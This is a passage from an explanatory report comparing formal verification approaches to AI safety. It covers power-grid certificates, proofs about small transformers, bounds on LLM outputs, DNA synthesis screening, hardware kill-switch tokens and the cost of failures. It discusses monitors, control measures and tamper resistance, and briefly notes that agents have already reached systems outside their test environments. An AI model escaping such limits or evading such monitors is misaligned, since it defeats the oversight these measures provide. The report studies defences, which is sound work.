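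All of this took place in an industry-standard power simulator, not on real equipment. The proof used simpler equations, whose voltages differed from the simulator's by up to 0.21 per cent in 100 test runs, and the theorem does not account for this small difference. Each combination of devices needed its own barrier function, with between 41 and 92 terms. The proof also assumed that the battery did not switch between charging and discharging during a run.

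### Certificates that a neural network proposes

Nobody could guess a function with 92 terms, so a computer has to find it. The established method searches for polynomials, but it works only for plant whose equations are also polynomials, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) notes. A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, combine a network with an SMT solver:

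1. Train a small network until it meets the Lyapunov conditions on a sample of states.
2. Ask the solver for any state in the chosen region where the conditions fail.
3. If there is one, add it to the sample and train the network again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid Lyapunov function for the whole region.

In one of their examples, the solver found a counterexample to each of the first two attempts and accepted the third. As with AI-written proofs in Lean, nobody has to trust the network that proposes the answer, but they do have to trust the solver and the model of the plant. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses the same loop for barrier functions.

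The loop scales badly because the solver has to cover every combination of the state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) tested a method of this kind on a predator–prey model. The method took 47.5 seconds with two state variables and did not finish within 12 hours with three.

The paper's own method took 10.1 seconds with 100 variables. It requires the system to be monotone: raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. The power line is monotone because a higher temperature or load now never makes the line cooler later. Checking the highest temperature and load in a range therefore covers the rest of that range, so the method needs far fewer checks.

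| Grid layout | State variables | Average time | Simulator queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 118-bus | 118 | 9.7 seconds | 125 |
| IEEE 2383-bus | 2,383 | 30.4 seconds | 2,390 |
| PEGASE | 13,659 | 13 minutes | 13,666 |

These results are impressive for the method but are weaker evidence about real grids. The experiments used the layouts of standard test grids but modelled each connection point, or "bus", as a simple oscillator with a single angle. The method also assumes that only high values are dangerous, whereas a grid's voltage and frequency can also be too low. Alavi and colleagues point out that engineers can turn other systems into larger monotone ones, but that adds variables, and the result may be too cautious to be useful. Size isn't the only obstacle, since a biological model with 1,000 variables took almost four hours.

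### Combining certificates of parts

Another way to deal with size is to certify each part of a grid separately. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) does this for networks with more than 1,000 state variables. Certifying parts separately is hard because each certificate depends on how the neighbouring parts behave.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give general rules for combining such certificates. Their work had funding from ARIA, a British research agency. Each part has a safety condition $\varphi$ on its state $s$, an assumption $\alpha$ about its input $i$ and a guarantee $\gamma$ about its output $o$. If $s'$ is the next state, the part's certificate must show:

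$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(o)$$

Suppose the power line described above supplies a town and a charging depot for buses. The line stays at or below 90 °C if the total load is at most 70 MW. The town never draws more than 50 MW, and the depot draws at most 20 MW as long as the line's reported temperature is no higher than 90 °C. The guarantees for the line and the depot depend on each other, but the reasoning is not circular, because each output depends only on the state at the start of the step. If the line starts a step at or below 90 °C, the depot draws at most 20 MW during that step, so the total is at most 70 MW and the line is still at or below 90 °C when the next step begins.

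Stability is harder to verify part by part, because a chain of stable parts can still amplify a disturbance. If each of 20 devices in a chain amplifies a disturbance by 5 per cent, it grows to about 2.7 times its original size. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) trains certificates for string stability, a property that rules out this amplification.

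Probabilistic guarantees can also be combined. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) does this for learned controllers that carry out successive stages of a task. If each of five stages has at least a 99 per cent chance of success once the previous stage has succeeded, the whole task has at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

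Capucci and Myers leave practical tools for later work. Engineers would also have to find assumptions that neighbouring parts can meet. That would probably take most of the effort when different companies own the parts.

### Neural networks that set generator output

Every few minutes, grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce. They want the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line or letting any voltage leave its permitted range. This problem, called optimal power flow, is slow to solve exactly for a large grid. Neural networks can learn to approximate the solution, but Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* that the neural networks' worst violations of the limits could be substantial.

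*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) tested neural networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units on grids with 57 to 793 buses. One type predicted the generators' settings, and an ordinary solver then calculated the rest of the grid's state. This was 40 to 140 times as fast as the conventional method. The other type predicted every voltage directly and was about 6,800 to 60,000 times as fast.

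They then used α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, to calculate an upper limit on each network's worst violation for any demand between 60 and 100 per cent of normal. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty for large worst-case violations. These are the violations of generators' power limits on the largest grid, where one unit is 100 MW by the usual convention:

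| Network | Training | Worst in 5,000 tests | Verified upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts generator settings | Ordinary | 0.00 | 38.86 |
| Predicts generator settings | With penalty | 0.00 | 4.11 |
| Predicts all voltages | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Predicts all voltages | With penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The figure of 3,820 units is about 29 times the grid's normal load, so it mainly shows how imprecise the calculation is. The true worst case lies between the last two columns. The searches stopped after at most five minutes, and more time would probably have narrowed the gap.

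Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operational limits for large networks of this type. They calculated a bound on how far each limit could be exceeded, but most of the bounds are above zero, so they could not rule out violations of those limits. They proved that line overloads could not occur on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, they could only show that voltages would not go outside the permitted range by more than 35 per cent of nominal voltage, which they accept may be too much for widespread use.

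The monitor and backup arrangement may suit this task better than a proof about the network. Ordinary software can check each proposed setting before anyone uses it and fall back on the conventional method if the setting breaks a limit. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) makes the related criticism that using verification to decide whether to adopt such networks is expensive and too pessimistic. But checking each setting takes time, and networks that predict voltages directly would lose much of their speed. The check also covers only a steady state, so it doesn't show that the generators can move safely from one setting to the next.

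### ARIA's energy project

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to produce AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. In SAGEflex, one of its energy projects, Oxford researchers are developing ways for AI agents to coordinate cars, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026: a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the grid's limits, and a learned controller that adjusts the power used by processors in AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency. The page reports no proved guarantee for either.

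ARIA has since made cybersecurity its first priority. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann still lists energy among the later applications, along with medical-device controllers and industrial processes. She expects learned certificates to be important because directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be feasible.

### A proved controller with a long record

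The best evidence from the field comes from a conventional controller, the software that runs driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Engineers wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. They started from an abstract description of what the system must do and added detail in stages until they had a program, proving at each stage that the more detailed version still did what the previous one required.

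The result was about 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 statements to prove. According to figures published by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, software proved about 92 per cent of the statements automatically, and people needed roughly seven person-months to prove the rest. The seven person-months do not include writing the specification and the successive versions. According to accounts from the line's first decade, nobody found a bug in the proved software, in later tests or in service.

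This record is much longer than six weeks of attacks on a helicopter, although there was no unproved version of the software to compare it with. A proof can cover this kind of component well because the software enforces a few clear rules about speed, distance and doors. The proof still relies on the brakes and sensors working as specified.

A train has a simple safe state, because it can stop. Turning off a grid protects the equipment but causes the blackout the operator wants to avoid. A grid's backup controller therefore has to keep the power on, which makes it much harder to verify than an emergency brake.

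### Old equipment, changing plant and operators

Old equipment can help, since an existing controller with a long record is a natural choice for the backup, as in the microgrid. But after decades of repairs, old equipment may no longer behave as the original drawings show. An old power line may also lack a temperature sensor, in which case a monitor would have to estimate the temperature from the load and the weather, and allow for errors in the estimate.

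Physical plant also changes while it is running. A grid with 20 switches that can each be open or closed has more than a million possible layouts, and a certificate for one may not hold for another. Engineers could prepare certificates for the most likely layouts and let the backup controller handle the rest, provided its proof covers them. Calculating a new certificate after each change may take too long, because a fault can spread in seconds and the calculation took 13 minutes even for the simplified PEGASE model.

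A monitor that uses a learned certificate should show operators which limit the plant would break and the predicted path to it, as well as the certificate's value. An operator who reads "Line 12 will reach 90 °C in two minutes at this load" knows what is wrong and what to reduce, but the monitor might report only that the certificate's value has fallen to 0.03. With only that number, operators can't easily tell a real danger from a faulty sensor, and they may learn to override the monitor.

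### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

Proofs could reduce risk considerably if learned controllers take over fast decisions on large grids, because a single error could cut power to millions of people. Proofs would prevent less harm today, since operators rarely give these controllers direct control. The possible savings will probably increase the pressure to do so. ARIA (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, while AI Frontiers puts it at over £3 billion a year. A proof about a controller holds only if nobody has tampered with the controller, so the monitor needs protection from the software around it.

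Verifying limits on a single line, battery or solar inverter is highly tractable. A microgrid with a fixed layout is manageable too, but a national grid with realistic equations and a changing layout is beyond current methods. Progress on national grids probably depends on combining certificates for smaller parts.

Running a monitor takes little computation, since the microgrid's monitor only had to evaluate a polynomial every 3.2 milliseconds. Most of the expense comes from measuring how the plant behaves, proving the backup controller safe, and repeating both when the equipment changes. No grid study here reports the hours of expert work involved. An operator could estimate them cheaply by installing a monitor on one battery or solar plant, without letting it intervene, and recording how often the measurements fall outside the range that the model predicts.

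## The behaviour of general-purpose models

The controller of a power line has one job, and engineers can write down the limits it must respect. A general-purpose model can write a program, advise a patient and, with the right tools, manage a company's accounts. Ideally, its developers would prove that it never causes serious harm, whatever anyone asks it to do. In symbols, the claim would look something like this:

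$$\forall x \in \text{Inputs}:\;\; \neg\,\text{Harm}\big(\text{World}(M(x))\big)$$

The model $M$ turns an input $x$ into an output, $\text{World}$ gives the consequences of that output, and $\text{Harm}$ is true of the consequences that people want to rule out. $M$ is too large for current methods to analyse, no environment model covers everything that can follow from a piece of text, and $\text{Harm}$ has no formal definition. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others. For example, a complete analysis of $M$ would show which words it produces, but not what people do after reading them.

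### Proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that use a step called attention to calculate how much each part of a text should influence what comes next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input. To avoid this, the verifier needs either a structured set of inputs, such as all prompts that fit a template, or some information about how the network works.

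Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used knowledge of the network in proofs about its performance on a deliberately simple task. They trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single layer and about 8,300 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The task has only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all, which proves a network's exact accuracy. The computation required grows far too quickly for this to be practical on larger tasks.

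To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks choose the largest number. Each time a number goes up by 1, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4:

$$\text{attention}(t) \propto 3.4^{\,t}$$

The network then copies the number that receives the most attention. For 12, 41, 7 and 40, it puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 41 and 23 per cent on 40, so it outputs 41. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

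A proof can use these facts to skip most of the inputs. One proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than $64^3$, or about 262,000, such combinations. The proof assumes the worst case for everything it skips, including the slight effect of the numbers' order. Other proofs use more of the explanation and check even fewer cases.

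| Proof | Growth of the work with the number of possible values, $v$ | Estimated operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | $v^5$ | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $v^3$ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $v^2$ | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for limiting errors | $v^2$ | 2 million | 34.9% |

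Understanding the network made the proofs much shorter. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first and still guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found some evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of a given length. But the shortest proofs guarantee much lower accuracy than the networks achieve, because the explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise.

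In practice, such effects mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone shows that they must cancel out. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add a random error of plus or minus one unit. The total error is typically about 10 units, but the worst case is 100. Each layer can also magnify the errors from the layer before. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured a similar effect in ordinary networks when they used a cruder method for part of the calculation. The cruder method loosened the bounds by up to 6 units for a four-layer network and by nearly 800 for a six-layer one.

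Later work has mostly extended the idea in other directions rather than to much larger models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention that hold for all small changes to one input, for example that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention. This makes an observation about the network more reliable, but it doesn't show that the output is safe, and the small changes may not include any other sentence that a person could type.

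Developers could also train a network so that small changes in its input never change its output much. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* concludes that this reduces accuracy and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss. A language model has to react strongly to some small changes, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning.

The largest transformers with a proof of overall accuracy in this work have thousands of parameters. A language model with four billion parameters is nearly half a million times as large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it was a plain network with one hidden layer, and they did so to measure how much memory the calculation used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still finds a clear gap between explaining a model's mechanisms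 and guaranteeing its safety. Most current methods explain the choice of a single token, and even then they may find one mechanism and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### Bounds on what a model writes

Some researchers avoid the size problem by analysing the text a model generates instead of its weights. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to several steps of text generation. Such a tool can follow the possible continuations of one prompt and add up their probabilities. Suppose the harmless answers it finds have a total probability of 95 per cent and the harmful ones 0.1 per cent. It hasn't explored the remaining 4.9 per cent, so the probability of a harmful answer is between 0.1 and 5 per cent. Searching further can narrow that range. The method works for a model of any size if the tool has access to the model's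 probabilities, but the result applies only to that prompt.

Very rare failures need methods other than random sampling. By the 95 per cent standard used for a self-driving car's test miles, testers sampling at random would need about three billion harmless answers in a row to show that fewer than one in a billion is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which testers need fewer samples because they use unsafe versions of the model, then correct for how much more often those versions misbehave. The paper's own method is meant to give rigorous bounds on such rare events. The required bound depends on how much people use the model. If it answers a billion prompts a day, a proved limit of one harmful answer per million would still allow 1,000 harmful answers a day.

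All of these methods need a program that can recognise a harmful answer. If one existed, developers could use it to check every answer and release only those that pass, without analysing the network. The proof that no harmful answer is released would be short, however large the model. So for a model that only writes text, the size of the network is a smaller obstacle to verification than the definition of harm.

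### Why harm is hard to define

A pharmacist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose. Defining harm by the text alone means allowing or blocking the answer for both, which either gives the poisoner dangerous information or denies the pharmacist useful information. Defining harm by its consequences requires predicting what each reader will do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem for chatbots, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world.

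Dalrymple and colleagues mention several alternatives. One is to require that a model never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. This avoids predicting the consequences of the advice, but someone would have to define and measure the model's beliefs, and the model could still do harm by mistake. Another is to use a neural network to recognise concepts that nobody can define by hand. The proof would then establish safety only as that network judges it, and an attacker could look for harmful text that the network accepts. They also suggest using several specifications at once, which reduces the damage from a mistake in one of them but not from an omission they share.

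Harm to other people's computers seems easier to define, but proving that an agent won't cause it would require a very detailed environment model. An agent might send ordinary requests to a database on the internet and trigger an unknown bug that deletes the data. To prove that this can't happen, the model would have to include the code of that database and of every other system the agent might contact. Proving that the agent can't contact those systems is much easier.

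### Safe DNA and forbidden DNA

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only guaranteed way to control AI systems that are more intelligent than people. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and releases it from drones. They propose requiring proofs at every stage, so that a DNA synthesis machine, which assembles DNA from a written sequence, would not run without a proof of safety.

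A provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before allowing an action, would enforce this. Whoever wants the DNA has to supply the proof, so the machine only has to check it.

The difficulty is in the theorem, because proving that a sequence is safe for humans requires a model of what it could do in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry. For comparison, in 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of a bacterium with an unusually small set of genes. A machine that required a proof that each sequence was safe would refuse nearly everything, including DNA for vaccines and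 medical tests.

A narrower claim needs no model of the body. Let $L$ be a list of dangerous sequences. The machine must satisfy:

$$\text{makes}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no part of } s \text{ matches an entry in } L$$

This is a statement about software that compares strings of letters. Engineers would have to prove that the software checks every part of the sequence, and that no instruction reaches the chemical equipment without passing the check. People have already completed similar proofs of both kinds for other software.

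The specification must still define what counts as a match. A listed sequence of 200 letters has 600 versions that differ in exactly one letter, and a rule that requires an exact match would permit all of them. A better rule would also block close matches, and engineers could prove that the machine follows it. The broader the rule, the more often it would block legitimate research. No such rule can detect a dangerous sequence that is unlike everything on the list.

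Provable contracts can also check digital signatures, so the machine could require an expert committee's signature on each sequence. The committee would then make the biological judgement, and the proof would show only that the machine follows it.

| Claim about the machine | What the proof needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It makes only sequences that are safe for humans | A model of human biology | Nobody has the model |
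| It makes nothing that matches the list | A list and a matching rule | Unlisted dangers |
| It makes only sequences that a committee has signed | A signature check and protected keys | The committee's mistakes; slower research |

All three claims also depend on the hardware. A proof about a design does not show that the physical machine matches it, or that nobody has replaced the machine's controller. Critics conclude that authorities would have to inspect such machines continually. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys the machine needs to work. This is a reasonable answer, but they list formal models of tamper detection among the problems still to solve. Machines without these protections would also remain in use.

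### The objections and the replies

Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, says he likes formal verification and wants it to be part of AI safety research, but he objects to claims that AI safety could rely mainly on it. Other critics have made similar arguments since 2024, and defenders of guaranteed safe AI have answers to many of them.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the weights of even a small language model are impossible to reason about. He adds that proofs about exact numbers are irrelevant to networks that use rounded ones. Rounding is the smaller problem, and Gross and colleagues account for it in their proofs. Defenders of formal verification mostly agree with him about the weights. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a verifier can check an AI system's output instead, which gives a guarantee even if nobody understands the system. Tegmark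 and Omohundro expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks. They would have AI write ordinary code with a proof, or extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code.

Checking outputs fully answers the objection when a program can assess the output, as it can with code or a generator setting, but it does not help with an essay or medical advice. Extraction is much more speculative. The rule that Gross and colleagues found in their networks amounts to one line of ordinary code, but nobody has rewritten a whole language model this way. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are special because they learn well, and that other programs can run what the networks have learned just as efficiently. This may be true of skills that follow compact rules, but recognising a face or judging the tone of a letter may not have a description short enough to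 verify.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer to spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. They also propose conservative models, which allow for anything people might do instead of predicting their behaviour.

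Explicit assumptions are an advantage because other people can test them. Conservative models also work well when physics limits what can happen, as it does for cars, but there is no similar limit on what someone might do after reading a message. If the model allows every possible reaction, no message is provably safe, and if it excludes some, someone has to justify excluding them. The second objection therefore still applies to general-purpose assistants.

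Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof requires a much broader model than an attack does, because it has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker only has to model what affects one working plan.

A related criticism is that proofs about the physical world can never be certain. Defenders can fairly reply that Dalrymple and colleagues accept upper limits on the probability of failure, as engineers already do for bridges and aircraft. But an average failure rate means little when someone is trying to cause a failure. If a synthesis machine wrongly accepts a dangerous request 1 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99.3 per cent chance of success. Against attackers,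 the limit has to hold for the worst input and over many attempts, which is usually much harder to prove.

Tegmark and Omohundro base a more general argument for proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. This is correct for a precisely described system, but it doesn't show that the proof is short enough for anyone to find or check. For ten-token prompts, the most obvious proof has $10^{47}$ cases. People may also fail to find a proof that exists, so the lack of a known proof doesn't mean the system is unsafe. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the axioms describe the real world.

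Older objections were more sweeping. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and points out that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that current physics is accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate. The larger problem is limited knowledge of particular things, such as human cells. They acknowledge that physical laws alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about those cells. They suggest inferring such facts from data, with a generous margin for error, but for a new molecule the margin might have to be so wide that the proof would fail.

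Critics also doubted that AI would help in time, but the defenders have been partly right. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon be able to prove program properties automatically, and agents have since written millions of lines of proof about Signal. This progress has helped much less with defining harm or modelling biology, the parts the critics considered hardest.

### Verified tools and the demand for agents

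Developers could avoid these problems if they stopped building general agents and used AI only to develop verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds supports developing such tools but gives two reasons why they can't replace work on the safety of general models. Handwritten software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using learned models for them. And a system that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. Someone can ask it for the best next action, have a program carry out the answer, and repeat.

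Tegmark and Omohundro propose to address this by controlling the hardware. Every manufacturer of powerful chips would have to ensure that its chips run only code proven to meet agreed safety standards. This would remove the choice between verified and unverified systems, but it would require worldwide agreement and would not cover chips already in use. It would also bring back the earlier problem, because the standards would have to define what a general agent must never do.

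Some hardware proposals can be verified without analysing a model's weights or defining harm. For example, a chip could stop working unless it regularly receives a new cryptographic token. The proof would only have to show that the chip never runs for more than, say, an hour after its last valid token, whatever model it is running. But somebody still has to notice that the model is dangerous and stop issuing tokens, and the model could do a lot of damage before the chip stops.

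Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore succeeds against a plan to replace general agents with verified tools. It is much weaker against using verified software to restrict what those agents can access, spend or manufacture, because demand for agents is then a reason to verify the restrictions.

### Risk reduction, tractability and cost

A proof that a general-purpose model never causes serious harm would reduce risk more than any other proof considered here, but nobody knows how to state it as a theorem. The proofs available now reduce risk very little by themselves. For example, one shows that a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers at least 95 per cent of the time. The method may help researchers test their explanations of larger models. Proofs about the equipment that a model could misuse are more useful. A synthesis machine that provably refuses to make any pathogen on a list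 of known ones would block one route to a catastrophe, whether the request came from a person or a model.

Proving that a general-purpose model is harmless is not tractable without a definition of harm and an adequate model of the world. Proving bounds on its output for a single prompt is tractable if a program can recognise the forbidden text. For synthesis machines and chips, it is tractable to prove that the software follows given rules, but much harder to prove that the devices resist physical tampering.

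The cost of the full proof is impossible to estimate. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival might be worth \$1 trillion or \$50 trillion, but those figures concern the value of survival, not the cost of the work. For small transformers, the computation costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is researchers' time working out what each network does. For DNA synthesis, the largest expenses would probably be updating the list, reviewing legitimate orders that the machine refuses, and replacing or modifying the machines already in laboratories.

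## The areas compared by risk reduction, tractability and cost

Across the seven areas, there is much better evidence about tractability than about risk reduction.

In the table, M marks a rating based on measurements, such as hours worked or problems solved. E marks an estimate that partly depends on assumptions, and J marks a judgement that no figure settles.

| Area | Provable now | Main failure left untreated | Risk reduction | Tractability | Cost |
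|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | The code does what a published standard requires | The specification omits something | Moderate (J) | High (M) | Low (E) |
| Kernels and networks | Programs stay isolated; no forbidden network path exists | An agent misuses a permitted connection | High (J) | High for networks, medium for kernels (M) | Low for networks (J), high for a new kernel (M) |
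| Tool permissions | No permitted call breaks a written limit | Harmful calls within the limits | High (J) | High (M) | Low (J) |
| Aircraft | Advice is acceptable in given situations | Sensor errors and unexpected turns | Low (E) | Medium (M) | High (J) |
| Cars | A safe following distance, given limits on braking | People and hazards the car doesn't detect | Moderate (J) | Medium (J) | High (E) |
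| Power grids | One line or a small grid stays within its limits | Faults that spread through a large grid | Low today (J) | Medium (M) | Medium (J) |
| General-purpose models | The accuracy of tiny networks | Almost all harmful behaviour | Low (J) | Low (M) | Unknown |

Risk reduction is the most important criterion, but none of its ratings is based on measurement. Measuring it would require counting failures over several years in two groups of similar systems, one verified and one not. The HACMS programme came closest to this, but its researchers changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the proofs.

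Network checks and tool limits rate highly on risk reduction because they work whatever the agent is trying to do, and because agents have already reached systems outside their test environments. Code rates lower because the Signal proof found nothing new, though code that nobody has reviewed would rate higher. Cars rate no higher than code because the best-proved driving rule would not have prevented any of the Waymo failures described earlier. Grid operators rarely give learned controllers direct control, so a proof would prevent little yet. Aircraft rate low because of the collision rate, and general-purpose models rate low because the available theorems are modest.

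The evidence on tractability is stronger. Agents have verified whole cryptographic libraries. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, cited by Ammann, off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust with the Verus tool, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use SMT solvers to fill in much of the reasoning, which probably explains part of the gap. Cedar's solver analyses permission rules in milliseconds. Kernels are rated lower than networks because their proofs still don't cover some parts of the system, such as attached devices. Aircraft and grids are in the middle because the methods work on small systems under simple assumptions. The rating for cars is only a judgement because it averages a provable braking rule and an unprovable perception system. Proofs about the accuracy of transformers still work only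 for tiny models.

AI agents can verify code for a few dollars a line, but the expert time needed for review has only been estimated. Network checks and permission rules use existing tools, though nobody has published how long companies spend writing the rules. A new kernel proof takes years of work. Cars need perhaps 100,000 hours of driving data, aircraft need regulatory approval at an unpublished cost, and grid operators have to measure their plant again whenever it changes. No cost can be given for a general-purpose model because no safety theorem exists for one.

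Checking network configurations and limiting tool calls currently rate highest, followed by verifying new code that guards other systems. Shared kernels come next because their high initial cost is spread over many users. The order of the physical areas is much less certain and could change quickly if learned controllers began running a large grid.

### What failures cost each year

Loss figures set an upper limit on what proofs could save. The British science ministry's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (DSIT, 2025) includes an estimate by the accountancy firm KPMG that significant cyber attacks cost UK businesses £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. The ministry describes such estimates as indicative, partly because the underlying data come mainly from the United States.

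Ammann gives a far larger figure for the world. She starts from a European Commission estimate of £5 trillion in losses for 2020, double the 2015 figure, and uses a projection she calls naive to reach £10 trillion by 2025. She counts 30 to 40 per cent of losses as "pure cyber", meaning they come from attacks that don't depend on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier. On this basis, she values a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more.

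That looks too high. £10 trillion would be about 11 per cent of world output, which is around £90 trillion, and more than twenty times the share that KPMG found for the UK. At the British share, the world would lose about £450 billion a year, of which £135 billion to £180 billion would be pure cyber losses. The true figure is probably higher because KPMG counted only losses to businesses, but including other losses seems unlikely to raise it to a trillion pounds.

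The share that proofs could address is uncertain too. Verizon (2026) reports that 31 per cent of data breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous edition's figure as 20 per cent. That edition is one of the two sources Ammann cites for her figure of 30 to 40 per cent. Verizon's figures are shares of breaches, not of money lost. If such breaches cost as much as other attacks on average, they account for about £4.6 billion of the UK's £14.7 billion. Saving all £4.6 billion would require verifying every program that attackers exploit. Verifying the programs behind a tenth of these losses would save at most about £460 million a year.

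American crime reports suggest a smaller share. Victims reported losses of $21 billion to the FBI for 2025, including $17.7 billion from fraud, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Most fraud relies on deceiving people, which proofs about software don't prevent, so proofs could address at most about 15 per cent of these losses. However, the reports omit much of the damage from attacks on software. Security Point Break (2026) notes that more than 3,600 ransomware complaints listed losses of only $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each, because many victims leave out downtime and repairs. By comparison, KPMG's average cost for a significant attack is almost £195,000.

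For the physical areas, the totals are larger or smaller than they need to be for this purpose, because they count every cause:

- The World Health Organization estimates about 1.19 million road deaths a year. Nearly all involve only human drivers, so proofs about automated cars could prevent almost none of them today. The relevant figure is the number of deaths that automated cars cause, which is small but will grow with the fleets.
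- Collisions involving jet transport aircraft happen about once in nine years. If each killed 300 people, the average would be 33 deaths a year. Better proofs could prevent only those that faulty advice causes.
- Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put the cost of longer power cuts in the United States at about $44 billion a year. Storms and faults in local equipment cause most of them, so a proof about a learned controller would have little effect.

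No reliable yearly totals exist for harm caused by agents misusing tools or by the behaviour of general-purpose models. Adding up the harm across areas would also require putting a dollar value on each death. At an assumed $10 million per death, airliner collisions would cost about $330 million a year, but a different value could change how aviation compares with cyber attacks.

### Why past losses cannot rank rare catastrophes

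A single cyber attack can account for a large share of a year's losses. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* reports that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.9 billion, equal to 13 per cent of KPMG's figure for the yearly cost of cyber attacks to all UK businesses. An average of earlier years would not have included this loss.

The problem is worse for events that have never happened. If an event hasn't occurred in $n$ years and its rate has been constant, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about $3/n$ a year. Thirty years without a trillion-dollar catastrophe caused by AI would therefore be compatible with one every ten years. The expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $100 billion a year, which is too wide a range to rank the areas by. The rate also hasn't been constant, because the AI systems of ten years ago could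 do far less damage.

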